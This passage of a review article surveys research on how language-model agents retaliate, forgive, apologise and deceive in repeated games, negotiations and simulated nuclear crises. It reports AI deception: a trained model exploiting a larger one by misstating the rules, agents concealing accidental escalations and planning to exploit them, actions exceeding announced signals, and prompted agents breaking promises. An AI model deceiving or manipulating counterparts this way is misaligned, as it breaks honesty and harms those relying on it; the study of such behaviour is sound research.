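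Outside the prisoner's dilemma, exploitation can be harder to recognise. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) analyses players that predict an opponent's next move from how often it has made each move before. An opponent can build up a misleading record of moves and then profit by changing its play. The best deception against a classic learning rule can be extremely hard to compute, even approximately, but an opponent can do harm without it.

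In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), opponents trained for profit got language-model agents to accept worse deals, mostly through ordinary negotiating tactics such as urgency and plausible-sounding constraints. Some agents accepted a loss even though they had a clear alternative that avoided it. The tactics could work without any change to the agents' weights, and the opponents' messages would have looked harmless in a normal security check.

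### Advantage Alignment for language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* examined whether training can make language models cooperate without leaving them exploitable. The researchers first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and rewarded each agent only for its own score.

The experiments used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B, and two bargaining games. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In Trust-and-Split, they exchange messages and then divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 to the other. Each agent sees only its own half of the information that determines who values the coins more. Together, the agents do best by sharing this information truthfully and giving all the coins to whoever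 values them more.

Any cooperative habits the models had from earlier training disappeared when they were trained on these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated some of the time at first but stopped during training. In the bargaining games, all the models ended up making greedy bids. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their private information but then claimed every coin.

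The researchers then adapted Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment to language models, with two main changes. The original method uses a neural network to estimate how good each position is, which is often unreliable for language models. The new version instead runs several complete games from the same random starting conditions and compares each game's return with the average of the others. The agent also plays half its training games against earlier versions of itself, so it doesn't adapt only to its own latest habits.

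In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting Qwen agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, they lost only the first round. The table gives average points per round in the bargaining games, with the partner's points in brackets:

| Game | Agent | With a copy | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 134.0 (102.7) | 82.0 (86.5) |
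| Split No-Comm | Defector | 82.5 | 141.7 (68.3) | 82.5 (82.5) |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 (37.1) | 26.2 (30.0) |
| Trust-and-Split | Defector | 27.5 | 50.6 (17.5) | 27.5 (27.5) |

Against defectors, the agents earned only slightly less than they would have by defecting themselves (0.5 points less in one game and 1.3 in the other). A partner also earned more by cooperating with them than by defecting (102.7 vs. 86.5 in Split No-Comm and 37.1 vs. 30.0 in Trust-and-Split). However, the agents took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators, so a partner that made concessions without defending itself would still have been mildly exploited.

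Tests with trained exploiters were more demanding. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, run with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes did so by misstating the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. But the same kind of exploiter learned to cooperate when trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent.

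This is good evidence that reciprocity can protect a language model, because the exploiters could search for weaknesses and were rewarded for finding them. But the method was unreliable. In each bargaining game, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which lowers the averages in the table. With the same settings, all three attempts to train an Olmo 3 model in Trust-and-Split failed, and the model's output became malformed.

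The agents' recovery from conflict also resembled tit-for-tat. In one sample game, an agent punished a greedy proposal and cooperated again after its partner did. The tests don't show whether the agent would have made the first conciliatory move.

### Limiting the loss from a conciliatory move

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on losses. An agent can track how far its total score has fallen below what mutual defection would have given it, and stop cooperating when the gap reaches, say, 2 points. ShapeLLM's partner lost about 0.9 points a round by this measure, or 18 points in a 20-round game. A 2-point limit would have ended the exploitation after two or three rounds of each game. The limit has to be outside the trained policy, because otherwise a shaper could train the agent to ignore it.

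A loss limit doesn't detect extortion, because an extorted agent still earns more than it would from mutual defection. To detect it, the agent has to compare its own gains with its partner's. The generous player from Chen and Fu's analysis does this implicitly and can also end a feud. One version always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and cooperates 30% of the time after being exploited, 80% after exploiting its partner and 20% after mutual defection. Starting from mutual defection, two such players take about eight rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, and then keep cooperating unless one makes a mistake.

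No partner can average more than 3 against this generous player, so a partner never scores higher by exploiting it than by cooperating. Against a permanent defector, the generous player averages 0.78 points a round, 0.22 less than under mutual defection, while the defector averages 1.89. That loss never ends, so the player would still need a limit on its attempts to cooperate, or a rule for making fewer of them as failures accumulate.

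In more complex games, designers may not know the partner's payoffs or be able to calculate such probabilities. They can instead train the agent against opponents built to exploit it. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a learned update rule, which changes an agent's policy using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. In each of six rounds, the researchers trained an exploiter that could see the agent's current policy before choosing its own, added the exploiter to the pool of opponents, and continued training the rule.

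The rule had the best average score in a tournament of five games, ahead of methods that could observe their opponents' policies, and the best score in self-play. But during self-play training, each agent was rewarded with the average of both players' scores, which made cooperation easier to learn than it would be for purely selfish agents. Training against exploiters also protects an agent only against the weaknesses those exploiters find, so an agent that will meet unfamiliar opponents still needs a limit on how much it can lose.

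## Retaliation, forgiveness and concession in language models

Advantage Alignment trains a language model for the specific games it will play. Most models in use have had no such training, so how they respond to a defection or a concession depends on their general training and on the prompt. Researchers have observed such models in repeated dilemmas and in simulated international crises. Behaviour can change from one version of a model to the next, so an experiment's results may not hold for versions it didn't test.

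### Early models and a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round.

A grim trigger player would do the same, but so would a player that only maximized its own points. The partner kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so with the standard payoffs each further defection would earn it 5 points instead of 3. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defecting can be the best choice against a partner known to cooperate, especially if the number of rounds is known. A partner that retaliated would have been a better test of forgiveness.

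In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), GPT agents instructed to be fair or selfish played one another for five rounds. Two fair agents cooperated nearly all the time. Cooperation fell below 20% when one of the two was selfish and below 10% when both were. After a round of mutual defection, both kinds of agent rarely cooperated, although both sides would have gained from stopping. Exploitation can't explain this result, but five rounds left agents little time to recover the loss from a failed attempt to restore cooperation.

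Other models of the period were much more cooperative. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against partners that cooperated at random with a set probability. All three cooperated more than people usually do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) looked for lasting differences between developers' models across nearly 32,000 decisions in evolutionary tournaments, where successful strategies become more common. According to Payne's (2026) summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, each developer's models behaved consistently. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous among hostile players. Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly.

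Gemini's approach would protect it in a feud but give its partner little reason to make a concession, while OpenAI's models might end the feud but would be easy to exploit. The OpenAI result is almost the opposite of what Akata and colleagues found with GPT-4, so a developer's models may behave consistently in one set of experiments but differently with another version or prompt.

### Generous and extortionate partners

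*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, can tell a generous partner from an extortionate one. Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are ordinary instruction-tuned models, which gave only a short justification.

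Each model played 50 games against each of four scripted partners, with the standard payoffs. The prompt specified exactly 30 rounds and instructed the model to maximise its total score. Two partners were extorters of the kind Press and Dyson described, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5. The other two were generous. One accepted a shortfall from the full-cooperation payoff three times as large as the model's, and the other accepted one 1.5 times as large.

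The table gives each partner's chance of cooperating after each outcome. The last two columns show what a model would average per round in the long run if it always made the same move:

| Partner | After mutual cooperation | After the model exploits it | After it exploits the model | After mutual defection | Model always cooperates | Model always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extorter | 69% | 0% | 54% | 0% | 1.91 | 1.00 |
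| Mild extorter | 86% | 0% | 79% | 0% | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Mildly generous | 100% | 8% | 100% | 15% | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| Strongly generous | 100% | 18% | 100% | 36% | 3.00 | 2.23 |

The extorters open by defecting and never cooperate after mutual defection, so games against them also test whether a model will make a conciliatory move.

Jung and colleagues measured how much more often each model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones. They also measured how much more often it cooperated after mutual cooperation than after its partner had exploited it. Both differences are in percentage points:

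| Model | Generous minus extortionate | After mutual cooperation minus after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 93 |
| Qwen3-8B with a reminder | 80 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 | −28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a reminder | −10 | −18 |

Jung and colleagues treat large positive differences as a strength, because people also cooperate with generous partners and resist extorters. The researchers call the instruction-tuned models' behaviour "passive compliance". Llama cooperated more often after its partner exploited it.

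However, resisting these extorters is a mistake under the prompt's instruction, because their strategies are fixed. Over 30 rounds, a model that always cooperated with the strong extorter would earn about 55 points, while one that always defected would earn 30. The reasoning models mostly ended close to mutual defection with the extorters, so both sides scored low.

Qwen's difference of 93 points means that it cooperated at most 7% of the time after its partner had exploited it. It rarely made the second of the two conciliatory moves that an initiator usually needs.

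This may be because Qwen, in its written reasoning, often assumed that its partner would cooperate with some fixed probability p, and compared the expected payoff of cooperating in that round (3p) with that of defecting (4p + 1). Defecting always has the higher expected payoff in this comparison, which ignores any effect on the partner's later moves. A naive learner makes the same assumption about its partner.

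The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. With this reminder, Qwen cooperated steadily with generous partners, but its cooperation with extorters still collapsed quickly, and it still cooperated at most 9% of the time after being exploited. The reminder helped Qwen maintain cooperation but not restore it, and it made little difference to Llama.

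Another experiment tested whether forgiving players influence other players. Groups of five copies of the same model played ten-round matches without knowing which copy they were facing. In some groups, the researchers told two of the five to treat occasional defections as mistakes, retaliate only briefly and then try to restore cooperation. The other three did not receive this instruction.

When some players in the group were instructed to be forgiving, the remaining copies of Qwen cooperated 14 percentage points more often, and those of DeepSeek 12 points more. Olmo hardly changed, while Llama cooperated 12 points less and Gemma 9 points less. Because cooperation rose in some models and fell in others, a forgiving agent has to keep checking how its partner responds.

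### A betrayal followed by a concession

In April 2026, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested how an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would respond to a betrayal and then a concession. The agent played a Cournot game, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. A firm that produces x while its partner produces y earns

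x × (15 − x − y)

If both firms produce 3.75, each earns 28.1. If both produce 5, which is the Nash equilibrium, each earns 25. A firm that produces 5.625 while its partner stays at 3.75 earns 31.6 and leaves the partner with 21.1. These payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma, but a firm can also choose any quantity in between.

Both agents began by producing a quantity of 5. In round 2, the first agent cut its quantity to 4, which lowered its own profit from 25 to 24 and raised its partner's from 25 to 30. It then cut its quantity to 3.75, and by round 5 its partner was also producing 3.75. The first agent had in effect made a small, unilateral concession and enlarged it, much as Osgood advised, though it did not announce the concession.

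The researchers then took over the partner's choices. In round 6 they raised its quantity to 5.625, and the agent responded by producing 5. In round 7 they cut the partner's quantity to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75. The agent's retaliation was moderate and ended as soon as the partner cut its quantity, whereas GPT-4 had never forgiven a single defection.

This is encouraging, but it is a single illustration, and several details limit what it shows. Yao and colleagues describe each response as coming in the same round as the move that caused it, although the players are supposed to choose simultaneously. The partner also made a large concession, compensating the agent for the betrayal by producing 2.5, well below the cooperative quantity of 3.75. The agent might not have forgiven a partner that simply returned to 3.75.

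The prompt may also have affected the result. Yao and colleagues include a cooperative prompt for a related bidding game, which tells the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a partner that does the same and punish one that exploits it. If the Cournot agents had similar instructions, the test shows that Gemini can follow a reciprocal strategy, but not that it would choose one without being told to. With a plainer prompt that only asked for the highest total profit, agents changed their behaviour very slowly.

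### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

States in a crisis can escalate or back down in many ways, and they can say one thing and do another. Payne, of King's College London, simulated such crises in February 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers in a dispute over territory. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

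In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then declared an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action that could differ from the signal. Both models did this at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. A model therefore couldn't announce a concession and have its opponent read it before either of them acted that turn.

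The models chose from 30 actions, which they saw as verbal descriptions without numbers. Eight were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 were escalatory, from diplomatic protests to strategic nuclear war.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which accounted for 45 choices (6.9% of the total). In other cases, models de-escalated by switching to a less extreme form of pressure or attack.

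Threats also usually failed to make an opponent back down. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, in which one side said what it would do if the other took a certain step. The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 27% of them and stayed at the same level or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out.

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of actions at the nuclear level, which includes nuclear threats and alerts. After nuclear weapons were used, they de-escalated in 18% of cases according to Payne's main text, but in 4 of 28 cases (14%) according to a count in the appendix.

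Payne concludes that threats provoke escalation more often than compliance. The figures for conditional threats support a weaker claim, because the 73% includes opponents that neither escalated nor de-escalated. Judging the effect of threats also requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated in turns when nobody made a threat. Threats would look fairly effective if that rate were only 10%, but harmful if it were 40%.

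The three models differed considerably in how reliable their signals were and in how they coped with deadlines:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action close to signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Action more escalatory than signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Action less escalatory than signal | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
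| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 came closest to pursuing de-escalation. In games without a deadline it mostly held back, and its opponents took advantage. When it played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Two restrained models could therefore contain a crisis, but neither made a concession to end it.

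GPT-5.2 was no longer restrained when a scenario had a deadline. In those games it always used tactical nuclear weapons, usually reasoning that it would otherwise certainly lose. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure how much of the change the deadlines caused.

Claude's signals were reliable mainly when little was at stake. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level actions went further than it had announced. This illustrates Wheeler's objection to relying on trust built over minor issues.

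In one game against Gemini, Claude opened by returning to the starting line, even though the scenario included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack. Gemini responded by de-escalating. Claude then gradually escalated further than Gemini and won. The first two moves were a successful conciliatory exchange, but reciprocating left Gemini worse off.

### Accidents that nobody disclosed

Payne also built noise into the simulation by giving each action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more escalatory one. The simulation reported the accident to the model that had chosen the action but showed its opponent only the result. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

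The simulation prompted models to consider disclosing their accidents, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to benefit from the confusion. Claude, for example, wrote that an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human bias towards explaining other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances. The simulation may have contributed to this mistake, because each model saw a record of its opponent's signals and actions that marked large gaps between the two as escalation beyond the stated intention. The worst cases stayed in the record for ten turns or more, so an accident looked like a serious deception and made trust hard to regain.

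The models didn't use information about their own accidental escalations to repair the damage. Each one had this information, so it could have behaved like a contrite tit-for-tat player.

### Why the models made no concessions

Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for the models to produce than escalation, or that the models may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation in their reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the scoring and the scenarios gave them good reason not to concede.

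The models often cite reputation in their written reasoning. In one game, Claude chose a large escalation because otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". But the models' instructions already described such consequences. In one scenario, allies would reconsider their commitments if a leader backed down, and in another, backing down would set off challenges around the world. The models may therefore have cited reputation only because they were following their instructions.

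Concern for reputation can also favour cooperation. Jung and colleagues had models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and in some cases told them that future opponents would see their choice. This raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points among reasoning models and 4 points among instruction-tuned models. In that study, cooperating improved a player's public score, whereas in Payne's scenarios the onlookers were watching for signs of weakness.

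Payne hypothesizes that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings reward a model for helpful and harmless answers. This is hard to assess because Payne had no access to details of the training. It isn't obvious why training that discourages aggression would also discourage symbolic gestures of restraint.

The scoring gives a simpler explanation for most of the pattern. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action took territory from the other, and it took more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A model could propose a ceasefire, but no rule allowed a ceasefire to end the game.

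Payne compares the game's structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma because both sides move at once. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides could not both do better by showing restraint. Restraint spared their forces, but the side with more territory still won. Horowitz raised a similar objection to GRIT.

The scoring doesn't fully explain why the models avoided the smallest concession. On the hidden scale from −95 to 1,000, returning to the starting line counted as 0 and a symbolic gesture as −5, so the gesture would have lost hardly any more territory. Yet models chose to return to the starting line 45 times and never chose the gesture. The wording of the options or the models' training may explain this.

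Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one feature at a time. If models began to concede when mutual restraint raised both sides' scores, the original scoring was probably responsible. If they began to concede when the scenarios didn't mention onlookers, or when they could concede in secret, reputation would be the better explanation. If neither change had any effect, researchers could compare versions of the same model from before and after its final stages of training.

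### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for single decisions, with no opponent or score. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences to some scenarios. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

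In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common, reaching 22% of answers for GLM. In Payne's study, by contrast, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between model versions can't explain the whole contrast. The game's repeated pressure, scoring and hostile opponent probably matter a lot. The comparison is still rough, because a model makes many decisions in each game and a single choice to launch a nuclear strike is enough for the game to be counted as one with nuclear use.

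Jensen and colleagues also tested alarming language by adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Alarming language alone had a modest effect, though Payne's scenarios were longer and more insistent.

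In the arms-control scenarios, the models chose whether a country should cooperate with an agreement. GLM declined in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE cooperated in 59% and GPT in 56%. Restraint in a crisis did not reliably predict cooperation on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

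These refusals may partly reflect the limited choice of answers. When the researchers repeated a few arms-control prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed some form of conditional cooperation each time. That is more conciliatory than a refusal but, like the conditional note in Lindskold and Finch's experiment, it leaves open which side will move first.

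The answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt with the options in a different order. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Agreement on arms control was higher, at 65%.

These models were not answering at random. Even a model that picked the same option 85% of the time would give five identical answers only 44% of the time. But that much variation would quickly undermine reciprocity. If two tit-for-tat players started by cooperating and each made the wrong move 15% of the time, each player's chance of cooperating would fall to 58% after five rounds.

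The variation also makes Payne's results less certain. Each pair of models played only six games, spread over different scenarios, so one unusual choice could have changed the course of a game and, with it, much of a model's record. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern with confidence.

### Disarmament in Welfare Diplomacy

Language models have disarmed in a game that rewarded them for it. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers fight over territories called supply centres. The standard game has one winner, but in this version each player earns points every year equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of military units. A player with five centres and five units earns nothing. If it disbands three units, it earns three points a year but is easier to attack.

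Mukobi and colleagues analysed a simplified version with at least six players. All of them can disarm in the same year and have no reason to break the arrangement, as long as the others would respond to an attack by seizing the attacker's centres. Everyone does better by disarming earlier, except with two years left, when a player could rebuild and seize undefended centres too late for the others to retaliate.

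GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B were among the models that played ten-year games in which players could exchange messages. Most of the models reduced their forces over time. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 produced better joint results than random play, and GPT-4 did best.

This supports the idea that the scoring in Payne's simulation discouraged concessions, because reducing one's forces only lost ground there but earned points in the other game. But the other game also used models that were more than a year older and let them negotiate before they moved. Running the same models under both sets of rules would be a fairer comparison.

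The disarmed players were very vulnerable to exploitation. The researchers built an exploiter that behaved like a normal GPT-4 player until the others had few units left or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy trained by reinforcement learning to conquer territory, and finally disarmed to collect points. A single exploiter gained from this strategy. Language models simply told to exploit others were much less effective.

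The other players failed to defend themselves even when the attack was obvious. They kept disbanding units next to aggressive neighbours, didn't organise a joint response, and continued to describe the exploiter's intentions as peaceful long after it started seizing their centres. They had disarmed early, as in the simplified game, but without the threat of retaliation that made early disarmament safe there.

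## Announcements, apologies and promises between AI agents

An announcement helps to end a feud only if the partner has a reason to believe it. Players in Welfare Diplomacy could negotiate before they moved, but their agreements were not binding. The models in Payne's crisis games could also declare one thing and do another, and Claude did so more often as the stakes rose.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitments

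Messages differ in what backs them:

- Cheap talk costs nothing to send and binds nobody, such as a promise that the sender is free to break.
- A costly signal takes something from the sender, such as a payment to the partner along with an apology.
- A binding commitment makes the promise impossible to break or attaches a penalty to breaking it. Someone or something has to enforce it.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a sender benefits if its partner cooperates, whether the sender cooperates (3 points instead of 0) or defects (5 instead of 1). An honest sender and a liar would therefore make the same promise, and the partner learns nothing from it. Game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which the partner ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to choose them carefully.

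Cheap talk can be informative if the players' interests are similar enough. Two friends who want to attend the same concert have no reason to lie about where they are going. It can also be informative if the players will meet again, because a liar loses credibility. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection and one promises to cooperate. If the promise is a lie and the partner believes it, the sender gains 4 points once (5 instead of 1). If the sender keeps its promise and the partner cooperates in return, the sender gains 2 points in every round. If the partner would never believe a liar again, honesty is worth more when 2/(1 − δ) > 4, or δ > 1/2.

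A player that expects to leave soon has less to lose. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that this is a particular problem for AI agents. People can start and stop them at will, so an agent may not last long enough to build a reputation.

Requiring the sender to give up points can help here. At δ = 0.9, restoring cooperation is worth 20 points to a player that stays, but only 4 to a player that plans to defect once and leave. If sending the message requires giving up between 4 and 20 points, only the honest player has a reason to send it. These points can also go to the partner. A transfer of 1 point covers what the partner loses by cooperating with a defector, but the transfer has to exceed 4 points to make lying unprofitable.

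### How messages affect small language models

Theory doesn't settle how language models will respond to cheap talk, because a message may change a model's behaviour without telling it anything about its partner. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half the games, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

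The agents switched between their two actions in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% with them. With messages, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs also rose.

Most of the improvement came from two models, Qwen and Granite, that behaved very oddly without messages. About 92% of silent Qwen agents and 83% of silent Granite agents switched moves after every round. In two of the other games, most pairs that alternated this way moved together from mutual cooperation to mutual defection and back. Two tit-for-tat players could not produce this pattern, so these agents were not in a feud. Messages made their play steadier, which is different from repairing trust. In the other two models, Gemma and Falcon, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

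### Recovering from errors

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested recovery from conflict more directly. Pairs of Gemma 3 12B agents played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each intended move had a 10% chance of being flipped. The agents were told that unintended moves could happen and that the chance of another round was 70%, just above the 2/3 needed for tit-for-tat to deter defection.

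In games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and its partner read it at the start of the next round. An agent could use the sentence to explain its last move and promise its next one. Neutral agents had no instructions beyond the game. Benevolent agents were told to care equally about both players' payoffs, and deceptive agents were allowed to mislead their partners. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

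In one game without messages, two neutral agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other's strategy. The agents then copied each other's moves out of step, so that one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting but hoped both could cooperate from then on. They did so in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating.

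Across all games, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22. Messages probably also made such a return easier to recognise. If these figures describe intended moves, more than half of silent agents' cooperative moves after mutual defection were accidents, compared with about 28% with messages. A partner in a silent game therefore had good reason to ignore an isolated cooperative move, which is the problem Osgood's announcements were meant to solve.

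The agents were still not very cooperative. Even benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds with messages, up from 28% without.

Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. The deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and in 75% of those in which they cooperated, so their partners could learn almost nothing from a promise. These agents were prompted that they could deceive, so their figures don't measure how often models deceive without such a prompt.

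Deceptive agents didn't score well in the two-player game, because a partner could respond by defecting. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also modelled populations in which higher-scoring types of agent became more common. Deceptive agents died out when agents could send messages, but a population of them was sometimes stable without messages.

The results were worse in a four-player public goods game similar to Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. In each round, players either harvested apples or cleaned up pollution. The table shows average points per round when one deceptive agent joined three others:

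| Other players | Deceptive agent, no messages | Deceptive agent, messages | Each other player, no messages | Each other player, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent pledged to clean, and the others cleaned more often than they did without messages. They couldn't exclude it from the harvest, and if they stopped cleaning, they would also hurt one another. A conflict among several parties may have the same weakness if de-escalation benefits everyone, including a party that only pretends to take part.

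A simple classifier trained on the deceptive agents' internal activations separated intended defections from accidental ones almost perfectly, though the data included only 25 accidental ones. The agents' written reasoning did not reveal which promises they meant to break. The classifier's accuracy suggests that a developer might be able to check its agent's promises. A rival usually can't, because it has no access to the model's internals.

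### Who apologised and who then cooperated

An apology is a message about a past defection, and it usually implies a promise about the next move. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.8. They collected 8,640 records of games between two copies of the same model.

The researchers told both agents how the first round had supposedly ended instead of letting them play it, so that every outcome could be tested equally often. Each agent then decided whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. After seeing the other's decision and message, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the trial ended. In most trials, the researchers also told the agents about one earlier round, including who had apologised in it.

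Payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the basic version, mutual cooperation gave each agent a penalty of 2 and mutual defection a penalty of 6. If only one agent defected, it received 0 and its partner 10. Two other versions changed the penalties for mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and rarely otherwise. Mistral often apologised after its partner had exploited it. After a one-sided defection, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had.

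The next table shows how often each model cooperated after apologising, and how often its partner did:

| Model | Model, after its one-sided defection | Partner, after that defection | Model, after mutual defection | Partner, after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
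| Mistral Large 3 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising. When the apology came after mutual defection, their partners nearly always cooperated too. The apologies may not have caused this de-escalation, because the two agents in each pair were copies of one model with nearly identical prompts and might have made the same choice even if neither had paid attention to the apology. They also apologised so consistently that there were hardly any cases without an apology for comparison.

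The results after a one-sided defection are more informative, because the two agents were in different positions. Gemini almost always cooperated, but its partner did so less than half the time. The partner may have been retaliating once before cooperating again, as a tit-for-tat player would, rather than rejecting the apology. If the apologising agent accepted this punishment, as a contrite tit-for-tat player would, cooperation could resume a round later. The trials ended too early to distinguish a single retaliation from a lasting refusal.

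When Claude did not apologise after a one-sided defection, it cooperated at a rate of 0.41 and its partner at 0.46, both well below the rates after an apology. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after mutual defection, cooperating at a rate of 0.49 if it had apologised and 0.94 if it had not. These are associations, since the agents chose when to apologise. The circumstances that led Claude to apologise may also have led both copies to cooperate.

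Mistral's apologies after being exploited were especially unreliable. In all 30 trials without information about an earlier round, both agents apologised and then defected. With that information, they reached mutual cooperation in 21.5% of trials.

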